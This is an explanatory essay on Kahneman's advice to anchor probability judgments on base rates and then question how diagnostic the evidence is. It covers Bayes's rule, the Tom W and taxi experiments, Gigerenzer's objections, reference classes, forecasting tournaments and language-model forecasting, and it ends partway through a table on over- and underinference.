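# Kahneman's two-step recipe for judging probabilities: start from the base rate, then weigh the evidence

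## What Kahneman's recipe says and where it came from

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), a psychologist, spent much of his career studying the mistakes people make when they judge probabilities. He received the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, his 2011 book for general readers, the chapter "Tom W's Specialty" ends with two instructions for judging how likely something is. The first is "Anchor your judgment of the probability of an outcome on a plausible base rate," and the second is "Question the diagnosticity of your evidence."

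A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a relevant group. If 3% of graduate students study computer science, the base rate is 3% for a graduate student about whom nothing else is known. Deciding which group is relevant is a separate problem. Diagnosticity is how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis over its alternative. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia because so many people without pneumonia also cough.

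Kahneman thought both ideas were straightforward, but he admitted that nobody had ever taught him how to apply them and that he still found doing so unnatural.

### Bayes's rule and the 11% answer

Both instructions come from Bayes's rule, which bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister, and which fixes how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 3% chance is the same thing as odds of 3 to 97. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

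posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, which here come from the base rate, are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence's diagnosticity. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

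Kahneman's example concerns a graduate student, Tom W, and a short description of his personality. Suppose 3% of graduate students are in computer science, and the description is 4 times as likely for a computer science student as for a student in any other field. The prior odds that Tom W is in computer science are 3/97, and multiplying them by 4 gives posterior odds of 12/97. These odds correspond to a probability of 12/(12 + 97), or about 11%.

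The same calculation works with counts of people. Out of 1,000 graduate students, 30 would study computer science and 970 would not. If the description fits 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, a ratio of 4, it fits 12 computer scientists and 97 others. Tom is one of those 109 people. The description has nearly quadrupled the chance that he studies computer science, from 3% to about 11%, but he probably studies something else.

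If the base rate had been 80%, the prior odds would have been 80/20, or 4. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%. The same description therefore gives a probability of 11% with the original base rate and 94% with this one.

Multiplication gives the same product in either order, so mathematically a person could start with the description and bring in the base rate later. The reason for starting with the base rate is psychological. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman argued that an intuitive impression tends to act as an anchor because it comes first, and that people who try to correct an anchored judgment usually stop too soon. Someone who reads about Tom W and thinks "computer scientist" will therefore allow too little for how few computer scientists there are. Starting with the base rate, which people would otherwise neglect, makes it the anchor instead.

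If adjustments from anchors are normally too small, a person who anchors on the base rate would adjust too little when the evidence is good. Kahneman does not discuss this problem in the chapter, but he does hold that people tend to overestimate how diagnostic their evidence is, which would make leaning too far towards the base rate a less serious mistake than leaning too far towards the evidence.

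### Judging by resemblance

The research behind the recipe began in 1969, when Kahneman invited Amos Tversky, a colleague at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, to speak to his seminar. As Kahneman tells it in the introduction to the book, Tversky described work at the University of Michigan on whether people are good intuitive statisticians. The Michigan researchers' answer was a qualified yes, but the seminar debated it and settled on a qualified no. Kahneman and Tversky then began inventing questions to test on themselves and later on others.

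Early in their work together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that they had identical and, in Kahneman's word, "silly" ideas about what some toddlers they knew would become. They expected an argumentative three-year-old to become a lawyer and another child to become a professor. They based each guess on how closely the child resembled a stereotype of the profession. They used the term representativeness for this habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype.

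Their best-known short illustration is Steve, whom a neighbour describes as shy, tidy and fond of detail. Asked whether Steve is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, most people say librarian, and hardly anyone thinks about farmers at all. But the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian, so the description would have to be more than 20 times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer before "librarian" became the better bet.

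Kahneman granted that resemblance is often a good guide. A very tall, thin professional athlete, for example, probably plays basketball rather than football. Resemblance misleads when the best-matching category is small or the description is unreliable, because neither fact changes how good the match feels.

### The Tom W study

Kahneman wrote the description of Tom W overnight, designing it so that resemblance and base rates would point to different answers. Tom is intelligent but not creative, orderly, given to corny puns and science fiction, and has little sympathy for other people. He fits the popular picture of small fields such as computer science but fits the largest fields badly. The next morning, Kahneman tried the description first on Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who was expert in statistics and sceptical of intuitive judgment. Dawes guessed that Tom was a computer scientist, but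 saw his mistake as soon as Kahneman said "base rate".

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the full experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. It used three groups. The first, of 69 people, never saw the description and estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students were in each of nine fields. The second, of 65, read the description and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The third, of 114 psychology graduate students at three major universities, read the description and were told that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests (which infer personality from responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots). They then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each.

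Five of the nine fields are enough to show the pattern. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

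Across all nine fields, the likelihood rankings correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the base rates. The second correlation is negative partly because Kahneman designed Tom to fit the small fields. The .97 is more informative, because the psychology students produced almost the same ranking as the similarity group even though they answered a different question, had extra information about where the description came from, and had taken several statistics courses.

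More than 95% of them judged computer science more likely than humanities or education. By the first group's estimates, the prior odds were about 3 to 1 the other way (20% against 7%), and the true odds were steeper. A good enough description could outweigh those odds, but the students did not think this one was good enough. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often a prediction from projective tests would name the right field at the first attempt, the median answer was 23%, compared with 53% for a prediction from what high school seniors say about their own interests and plans. Somebody who ignored the tests and always answered "humanities and education" would, on the first group's estimates, be right 20% of the time. So by the students' own estimates, the description barely improved on the base rates, yet they based their judgments on it.

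Kahneman and Tversky then varied the stated quality of the evidence. They gave new participants five sketches of ninth-grade boys and told one group that people make correct predictions from such sketches about 55% of the time. They told the other group 27%. The second group was less confident, putting the average chance that its first choice was right at .56 rather than .70. But its rankings were barely closer to the base rates, with an average correlation of .16, against .13 in the first group. When participants were given no sketch of a sixth boy, Don, the correlation rose to .74, which shows that they knew the base rates and could use them.

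These two failures correspond to the recipe's two instructions. Kahneman thinks a reader judging Tom W should stay very close to the base rates, slightly lowering the probabilities of the big fields and slightly raising those of the small ones.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the Tom W study, participants had to supply the base rates from memory. In a second study in the 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates, so poor recall could not explain any neglect of them. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions on the form were drawn at random from those 100. Another 86 people received the same form with the numbers reversed, 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Half of each group gave the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half gave the probability that he was a lawyer. The answers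 matched, so Kahneman and Tversky pooled them and reported them all as the probability of "engineer". Participants could earn a bonus if their estimates came close to those of an expert panel.

The design makes it possible to check the answers without knowing how diagnostic a description is. The likelihood ratio for any one description is the same in both groups, so dividing one group's posterior odds by the other's cancels it and leaves the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. For every description, the 70-engineer group should therefore give odds 5.44 times as high as the 30-engineer group. If the 30-engineer group answers 50%, the 70-engineer group should answer about 84%.

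The average estimates were 50% in the low group and 55% in the high group. That difference is small but statistically reliable, so even in this experiment participants did not ignore the base rate completely.

One of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. Dick is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which fits engineers and lawyers about equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the right answer is the base rate, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both. Participants also had to judge a man about whom they were given no information, and there the medians were exactly 30% and 70%. Since they used the base rate when they knew even less, their 50% for Dick was not just a way of saying "no idea". The uninformative description was enough to make them ignore the base rate.

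### Gigerenzer's objections

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer was the most persistent critic of this work. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied to a series of his articles, and the exchange was unusually bad-tempered for an academic journal. Four of his objections bear on the recipe.

One objection is philosophical. Frequentist statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency and refuse to assign one to a single event. If they are right, there is no correct probability that this particular man is an engineer, and Gigerenzer concluded that an answer that departs from Bayes's rule is not an error. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their main 1974 article involved single-event probabilities. That reply defends their research programme better than it defends the recipe, which is entirely about single cases.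 In the book, Kahneman treats a probability as a degree of belief and holds that the logic of probability constrains which degrees of belief a person can hold together. A strict frequentist will have no use for the two steps, but anyone who has to bet on, insure against or plan around a one-off event needs some such number and has to decide how to arrive at it.

Another objection, from Gigerenzer, is that many of the errors disappear when the question is about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. This objection has considerable merit, and Kahneman and Tversky had found some of the same effect themselves. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger, but 65% of respondents gave it a higher percentage. When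 they were asked how many of 100 men instead, the error rate fell to 25%. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, a class he taught for the website Edge, Kahneman (2011) said, "Percentages are terrible; the number of people out of 100 is easy," and told the evolutionary psychologists in the audience that he saw no controversy left between them on this point.

People can neglect a base rate even when they learn it from a series of individual cases, the format Gigerenzer recommended. In their reply, Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, one after another, with immediate feedback. One disease was three times as common as the other. When asked afterwards how often patients with a given symptom had the rarer disease, participants answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

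Gigerenzer also dismissed the Tom W result because people may reasonably disregard a base rate if they doubt that the case was drawn at random. In 1988, he and two colleagues had rerun the engineer and lawyer problem, letting participants draw the descriptions themselves, and he reported that base-rate neglect disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky reexamined his figures and found that participants' judgments for all six informative descriptions still deviated from the Bayesian answer toward the stereotype, by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points. They also noted that their own study of the ninth-grade boys had specified random selection and had matched the Tom W result. On the evidence the two sides cite, random drawing reduces the error but does not remove it.

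Gigerenzer's best criticism is of the theory. He complained that heuristics such as representativeness explain "too little and too much". If people underweight base rates, psychologists can attribute it to representativeness, and if people overweight them, to anchoring on the base rate and adjusting too little. Both errors have been reported. The collection *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* recounts that Ward Edwards and the first wave of researchers found people too slow to revise their beliefs, before Kahneman and Tversky found them ignoring the prior. In a blog post on the dispute, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Jason Collins also judges this the strongest part of Gigerenzer's case, and has much less sympathy for the attempt to discredit the findings themselves. The recipe relies on anchoring, an idea Gigerenzer thought too flexible, since it tells people to deliberately anchor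 on the base rate.

### How much of the original claim survives

Kahneman and Tversky at first believed that people always neglect base rates once they know something about the individual case. "That conclusion was too strong," Kahneman wrote in the book. The two had already corrected it in their 1996 reply, writing that people generally underweight base rates that an experimenter states outright, but do not ignore them. People use base rates more when the rate changes from one question to the next or when they are told to think like statisticians, and less when they are told to think like clinicians.

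People also use a base rate more readily when it suggests a cause. In a problem that Kahneman went through again in the 2011 class, a taxi hits someone at night and a witness, who is right 80% of the time, says it was green. If 85% of the city's taxis are blue and 15% green, Bayes's rule gives odds of 15/85 × 4, or a 41% chance that the taxi was green. Most people say 80%. If instead the two companies are the same size but blue taxis are involved in 85% of the accidents, the arithmetic is the same, but people combine the two figures almost correctly. They conclude that the blue drivers are reckless and treat that as evidence about this particular accident.

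Another finding on the same list fits the recipe less well. Krosnick, Li and Lehman found that people made more use of the base rate when it came after the description. If people anchored on whatever came first, they would have used the base rate more when it came before the description. The result does not refute the advice, because reading information in an order chosen by an experimenter is different from deliberately working out a starting figure and writing it down. But the case for doing the base rate first cannot rest on these laboratory studies alone.

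The 1973 experiments have not yet had a large modern replication. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned to repeat all seven studies in the paper as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the method before anyone collects data. Their posted abstract reports a sample of 1,309 Americans and effects found and not found, but according to a notice at the top, the text describes randomly generated data and collection had not begun. No results seem to have appeared since. The engineer and lawyer finding is better supported than this suggests, because many researchers, including Gigerenzer, have run versions of the problem and found the same error at varying sizes.

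The evidence is weaker for frowning, the remedy that Kahneman mentions with most surprise. In an experiment at Harvard, psychologists had half the students puff out their cheeks while working on the Tom W problem and the other half frown. Those who puffed out their cheeks ignored the base rates, as people usually do, while those who frowned showed some sensitivity to them. Kahneman concluded that frowning makes people think more deliberately, and that Harvard undergraduates, at least, neglect base rates out of laziness rather than ignorance. The same psychologists had also reported that people reason better when a problem is printed in a hard-to-read font, on the same theory that a little difficulty makes people think. Later studies with thousands of participants found no such benefit from the font. Those studies did not test frowning directly, but the frowning result seems to rest on one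 experiment, and the theory behind it has lost its best-known support.

Kahneman's broader diagnosis does not depend on frowning. Dawes saw his mistake after hearing only two words, and the people who ranked Don's likely fields used base rates without prompting. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman attributed the difficulty to accessibility. People override an intuition that breaks a rule they accept, he said, if the rule comes to mind early enough. He thought that training in statistics does not remove the intuition and helps only when something in the situation brings the training to mind.

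## Step one: choosing the base rate

In the Tom W problem, the relevant group, graduate students, was obvious. For most real questions, the forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Those cases form a reference class, which some forecasters call a comparison class. Taking the outside view means estimating from the record of a reference class before looking at the details of the present case, while the inside view starts from those details.

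Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues give examples of two kinds of reasoning in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Forecasters in a 2019 tournament were asked whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. One reasoned that Kim Jong Un does dramatic things when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last such launch had been in 2017. The first forecaster may have understood Kim better, but only the second one's remark helps to estimate the base rate.

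### From a question to a starting figure

The forecaster first writes down the outcome and the time span, precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether the outcome happened. The time span matters because the base rate depends on it. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in a year and the risk is steady, its chance of happening in any three-month period is about 2.6%.

Next, the forecaster lists candidate reference classes, ideally before looking up any frequencies, because this makes it harder to favour the class with the most agreeable answer. The forecaster then finds how often the outcome occurred in each class and either chooses one figure or combines several.

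For the missile question, about six three-month periods had passed since the end of 2017, with no launch in any of them. Six periods are too few to justify a forecast of 0%. A common correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which here gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%. But this count starts just after a year with a launch, and including 2017 would give a higher base rate.

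The same difficulty comes up in everyday questions. Suppose a traveller will miss her last train if her flight on a Friday evening in December lands more than 30 minutes late. She looks up last year's records and finds these (invented) figures.

| Reference class | Flights | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| This flight, whole year | 360 | 54 | 15% |
| All evening flights from the same airport, December | 900 | 270 | 30% |
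| This flight, Fridays in December | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The first two classes are both defensible, since one holds the route and airline fixed and the other the season and time of day. But one gives twice the starting probability of the other, and later evidence does not remove the difference. If she learns that the incoming aircraft is behind schedule, which is twice as likely before a late arrival as before a punctual one, Bayes's rule raises her probability of a late arrival from 15% to 26%, or from 30% to 46%.

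Her choice also affects what still counts as evidence. If she starts from the base rate for December evenings, she has already allowed for ordinary winter weather, so she should not treat winter as a reason to raise her estimate further.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and Bayes's rule doesn't specify which class to use. This is called the reference class problem. It has no general solution, but forecasters have several ways of handling it.

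One way to choose the base rate is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases. The third row of the table describes the traveller's situation best, but it contains only five flights, and a single different arrival would have moved the figure to 40% or 80%. Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist at the Hebrew University, discussed this trade-off for a taxi accident in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977). She suggested that someone who knows the mix of taxis in the part of town where the accident happened can use it in place of the city-wide mix. If the local figure is only an estimate, however, the city-wide figure still matters.

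A simple way to account for both is to count the broad class as some extra cases. If the traveller treats the 30% figure as worth 20 additional flights, 6 of them late, she has 9 late flights out of 25, or 36%. She chooses the number 20 by judging how closely December evenings in general resemble her flight. With 100 additional flights, the answer would be 31%.

Another way is to use several classes and average them. Bar-Hillel gave 117 people a problem of this kind. In one school of a university, 80% of doctoral students are male, but only 30% of students in the sociology department are. X is a doctoral student in sociology. How likely is X to be male? The median answer was 55%, midway between the two figures, although about 40% of people used only one of them. Bar-Hillel pointed out that the problem has no single correct answer, because it leaves out how the two characteristics are related.

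Averaging the doctoral and sociology figures ignores the share of men in the whole school. Suppose that, among men and among women taken separately, doctoral students are no more or less likely than other students to be in sociology. The odds that X is male are then the doctoral odds times the sociology odds, divided by the odds for the whole school. If half the school is male, that gives (80/20) × (30/70) ÷ 1 = 12/7, or 63%. If only 30% of the school is male, sociology has the same share of men as the school, so its figure doesn't change the estimate and the answer is 80%. Averaging is therefore a fallback for people who lack the overall figure, and it can be far off.

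Equal weights are also hard to defend when some reference classes fit the case much better than others, or when the classes overlap. For example, someone who averages the base rates of three classes that all consist of December flights has mostly counted the effect of December three times.

The forecaster can also report the spread. The traveller's reasonable starting points run from 15% to about 36%. If she would take an earlier flight at any risk above 10%, she can stop there, since every class leads to the same decision. If her threshold is 25%, the decision depends on which class she chooses, so it is worth looking for better records. The spread covers only the classes she thought of, so it is not a confidence interval.

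### Which base rates people accept

People do not treat all base rates alike. In the best-known demonstration, the taxi problem, an 80% reliable witness says that a taxi belonged to the smaller of two companies, which runs 15% of the city's taxis. Given that base rate, the witness has only a 41% chance of being right.

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that 80% is both the median and the most common answer. The most common answer isn't necessarily the majority's, and in Bar-Hillel's sample only 36% gave exactly 80%, while about 10% came anywhere near 41%. People make this mistake even though they understand the 15% base rate, which almost everyone gave as their answer when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness.

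When the 85% and 15% were instead the companies' shares of accidents, the median answer was 60%, though answers varied widely. That is about halfway between the witness's 80% and the correct 41%, so people use the base rate when it comes with a causal story, but they don't give it full weight.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which people judged whether a student had passed an exam. Some learned that 75% of the class had passed, or that 75% had failed, which suggests an easy or a difficult exam. Their estimates differed by 34 percentage points between the two base rates. Others learned that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which 75% had passed or failed. The base rate is just as relevant to a student from that sample, but these estimates differed by only 12 points.

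In Bar-Hillel's explanation, people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant items override the rest. Information seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case or suggests a cause. She tested this by making the evidence less specific to the case. She replaced the witness with a victim who remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of the smaller company's taxis had and 20% of the larger company's. The numbers were the same, but the median answer fell to 48%. Her results with causal base rates were less consistent. Five problems with identical numbers but different cover stories produced medians ranging from 38% to 75%.

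People who choose a reference class by feel tend to pass over classes that don't suggest a causal story. This preference is sometimes justified. In the taxi problem, the taxi was in an accident, so each company's share of accidents is a better base rate than its share of taxis, if both are available. The share of taxis is a good substitute only if the two companies' taxis are equally accident-prone. But when it is the only figure available, ignoring it amounts to assuming that the companies are the same size.

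### What the forecasting tournaments found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate ones "superforecasters". In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner turn Kahneman's first instruction into a routine of taking the outside view first and only then adjusting for whatever is special about the case.

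The project also tested training by randomly assigning some forecasters each year to a course that took less than an hour, and others to no course. The course began with comparison classes and also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases. All the forecasters then gave probabilities on questions that intelligence agencies cared about, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower scores are better. Over the four years, the trained group's scores were better than the untrained group's by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

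That is a good result for an hour of training, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused it. But the course also taught other things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the part about base rates. In the first year, a third group took a different course, on questioning assumptions, identifying causes and imagining best and worst cases, with no lesson on comparison classes. Its scores improved by 11%, as much as those of the group that learned about base rates.

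In the project's fourth year, researchers asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each forecast they explained, to find out which lessons mattered. Of the ten principles, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues call this evidence "far from decisive", because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment. They turned instead to the written explanations, training a program on 200 of them, half of which used a comparison class. The program then scored other explanations from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to use one. The researchers averaged each forecaster's scores and compared the average with the forecaster's accuracy.

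Among 485 people hired online for the 2019 tournament, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was .18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's data, which had 1,948 yearly records and included superforecasters, the correlation was .32, or about 10% of the variation. Comparison classes predicted accuracy in that data better than any other feature of the writing that Karvetski and colleagues measured. In the 2019 tournament, a measure of how far people weighed conflicting considerations did slightly better.

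These results don't establish that using comparison classes made the forecasts better. The program relied on words such as "year", "average" and "last", so it may partly have identified people who looked things up. It also gave higher scores to longer explanations, and people who wrote more were somewhat more accurate. Accuracy correlated significantly more strongly with the use of comparison classes than with length, so length doesn't fully explain the result. But careful people may be more likely both to use comparison classes and to forecast accurately.

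### Telling a language model to start with the base rate

Language models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change one instruction and keep everything else the same. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions, using 38 prompts. In the control prompt, they asked only for a probability. In another, "Base Rate First", which was based on Tetlock and Gardner's book, they told the model to consider the historical frequency of similar events before the details of the question, and to adjust from there.

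The "Base Rate First" prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.011, a slight improvement. For comparison, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The change was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in a simpler one that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models. A prompt to consider several reference classes lowered the score by only 0.004. In a follow-up with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues combined "Base Rate First" with an instruction to reason step by step and found no improvement.

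Telling the models to reason in Bayesian terms clearly worsened their score, by 0.030. It also pushed their forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 under the control prompt. The models may have overrated the evidence when updating explicitly, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. By July 2026, AI forecasters had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting accuracy (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In October, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

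The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. A live contest, which doesn't rely on the old forecasts, had a similar result. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

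Base rates may be part of the reason for the improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI systems have an advantage on questions about economic and other data series, where much of the work is looking up figures and establishing base rates. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, goes further in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He argues that AI is fast enough to ground "almost every part of a forecast" in historical base rates, whereas people have to fall back on judgment to save time. That is plausible, but the contests do not show how much of the accuracy comes from base rates, because they compare whole systems, which also search for news and combine the forecasts of several models.

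AI systems can also mistake a market forecast for a base rate, as people do. Good Judgment noted that when the *Financial Times* tested one system on US interest-rate decisions, its "outside view" for September 2025 consisted of betting odds and a tracker of market expectations. These are not base rates, because traders have already taken the latest news into account. A forecaster who starts from a market price and then adjusts for the same news counts it twice, although the price itself may well be a better forecast than any base rate.

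## Step two: deciding how far the evidence should move you

Kahneman's second instruction is to question the diagnosticity of the evidence. He gives no method for doing this, but one follows from Bayes's rule. The forecaster asks how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false, and how far she can trust the source.

### Estimating the likelihood ratio

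The usual mistake is to estimate only one of the two probabilities. A reader of Tom W's description judges that it fits a computer science student well and stops there. But if it fits 40% of computer science students and 40% of other students, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at the base rate. The ratio was 4 in the original calculation because the description fitted only 10% of other students. A longer description that fitted 0.4% of computer science students and 0.1% of other students would be equally strong evidence, because the ratio would still be 4.

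The share of students outside computer science who fit the description is an average over many kinds of people. If one in ten of these students is an engineer, and the description fits 40% of engineers but 7% of the rest, the average is about 10%. The description then favours computer science over the other fields as a whole, but it doesn't help distinguish a computer scientist from an engineer. The forecaster has to decide which alternative she is comparing with before she estimates anything.

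A forecaster should also adjust her estimate when the expected evidence fails to appear. With the same figures, a description that did not fit would have a ratio of 60% to 90%, or about 0.67, and would lower the probability from 3% to 2%. Before reading the description, she should expect roughly an 11% chance of a good fit, which would raise her estimate to 11%, and an 89% chance of a poor fit, which would lower it to 2%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average 3%, her starting estimate. If a good fit and a poor fit would both raise her estimate, she has got a ratio wrong.

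### How far to trust the source

Kahneman and Tversky gave two reasons to distrust the Tom W sketch. It was based on projective tests, which were notoriously poor at measuring personality, so Tom may never have been as aloof as the psychologist thought. It was also written when he was in high school, so he may have changed since.

Suppose the sketch has a 50% chance of being worthless, and a worthless sketch would read this way 10% of the time. An accurate sketch of a student outside computer science would also read this way 10% of the time, so the probability of such a sketch for those students stays at 10%. For a computer science student, it is 25%, halfway between the 40% for an accurate sketch and the 10% for a worthless one. The ratio therefore falls from 4 to 2.5, and the probability that Tom studies computer science falls from 11% to about 7%.

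The result depends on how often a worthless sketch would read this way. If the psychologist wrote much the same thing about every clever boy, so that the figure was 40%, the ratio would be 40% to 25%, or 1.6, and the answer would be below 5%.

Doubts about the source matter most when the evidence looks overwhelming. Suppose a DNA profile would match an innocent person once in a million times, but the laboratory mixes up samples and wrongly reports a match once in a thousand times (both figures are invented). Nearly all false matches then come from mix-ups, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 rather than a million, and a more precise DNA test would hardly raise it.

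Distrust can also look like bad reasoning. A participant who moves less than an experimenter thinks she should may not believe everything the experimenter told her. When a person fully trusts the evidence, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so making the evidence rarer under both hypotheses in the same proportion doesn't change her conclusion. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) proves that someone whose conclusion does change, but who otherwise updates like a Bayesian, behaves exactly like a Bayesian who is unsure how the evidence came about.

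### Counting the same clue twice

Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided it is independent of the pieces already counted. Three independent clues, each with a ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 64 and raise Tom's probability from 3% to about 66%. If the second and third clues come from two teachers who are only repeating what they read in the psychologist's sketch, the probability stays at 11%.

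Most real clues partly overlap. The forecaster can account for this by asking how likely the new clue is given the hypothesis and everything she has already counted. Suppose a teacher who never saw the sketch also calls Tom orderly. Among students who fit the sketch, the teacher might say this of 90% of the computer scientists and 60% of the others. The remark then has a ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability from 11% to about 16%.

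Intuition is a poor guide here, because people find it reassuring when clues agree, whatever the reason. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people are more confident predicting the final average of a student whose first-year grades are all Bs than that of a student with many As and Cs. But clues often agree because they are redundant, and redundant clues predict less accurately than equally valid independent ones, so people tend to be most confident when they have less information than they think.

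### The rule for quantities

Many forecasts are of a number rather than of whether something will happen. For these, Kahneman gives a parallel rule in the book's chapter "Taming Intuitive Predictions". The forecaster starts from the average, works out which value would match her impression of the evidence, and moves from the average towards that value in proportion to the correlation between evidence and outcome:

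prediction = average + correlation × (intuitive guess − average)

Kahneman asks the reader to guess the grade average of Julie, a university student who could read fluently at age four. Suppose the average at her university is 3.0 and her early reading seems about as impressive as a grade average of 3.8. If the correlation between early reading and university grades is 0.3, the prediction moves 30% of the way from 3.0 to 3.8, which gives 3.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 3.24. The prediction would be 3.0 for every student if the correlation were 0, and would reach 3.8 for Julie only if it were 1.

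People naturally behave as if the correlation were 1. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read descriptions of several student teachers, each giving one practice lesson. Some participants rated the quality of each lesson as a percentile, while others predicted each teacher's percentile rank five years later. The two sets of answers were identical, although the participants no doubt knew that one lesson is weak evidence of how good a teacher will become.

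A forecaster with past records can calculate the correlation, but without them she has to guess it, which is no easier than guessing a likelihood ratio. The rule also rarely produces extreme predictions. Kahneman accepts that this won't suit everyone. A venture capitalist, for example, may prefer to overrate many companies rather than miss the one that becomes enormous.

### Do people exaggerate their evidence?

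Discounting a doubtful source and shrinking a guess towards the average both make a forecaster more cautious. This caution is useful if people usually overrate their evidence, as Kahneman believed. In the best test so far, people overrated the evidence only when it was weak.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck more diamonds, or the reverse, and a computer had picked between the decks with equal probability. Participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Researchers express diagnosticity in such experiments as the chance of drawing a suit from the deck that has more of it. At 0.5, the card is no evidence for either deck. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 0.8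 to a ratio of 4.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and stronger evidence moved people further, but the difference was too small. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. Strength here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so doubling it means squaring the ratio. Participants overinferred when diagnosticity was below 0.6 and underinferred when it was two-thirds or higher. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers, and it crosses from overinference to underinference at a diagnosticity of 0.64, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The curve implies the following averages.

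| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct answer, starting from 50% | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

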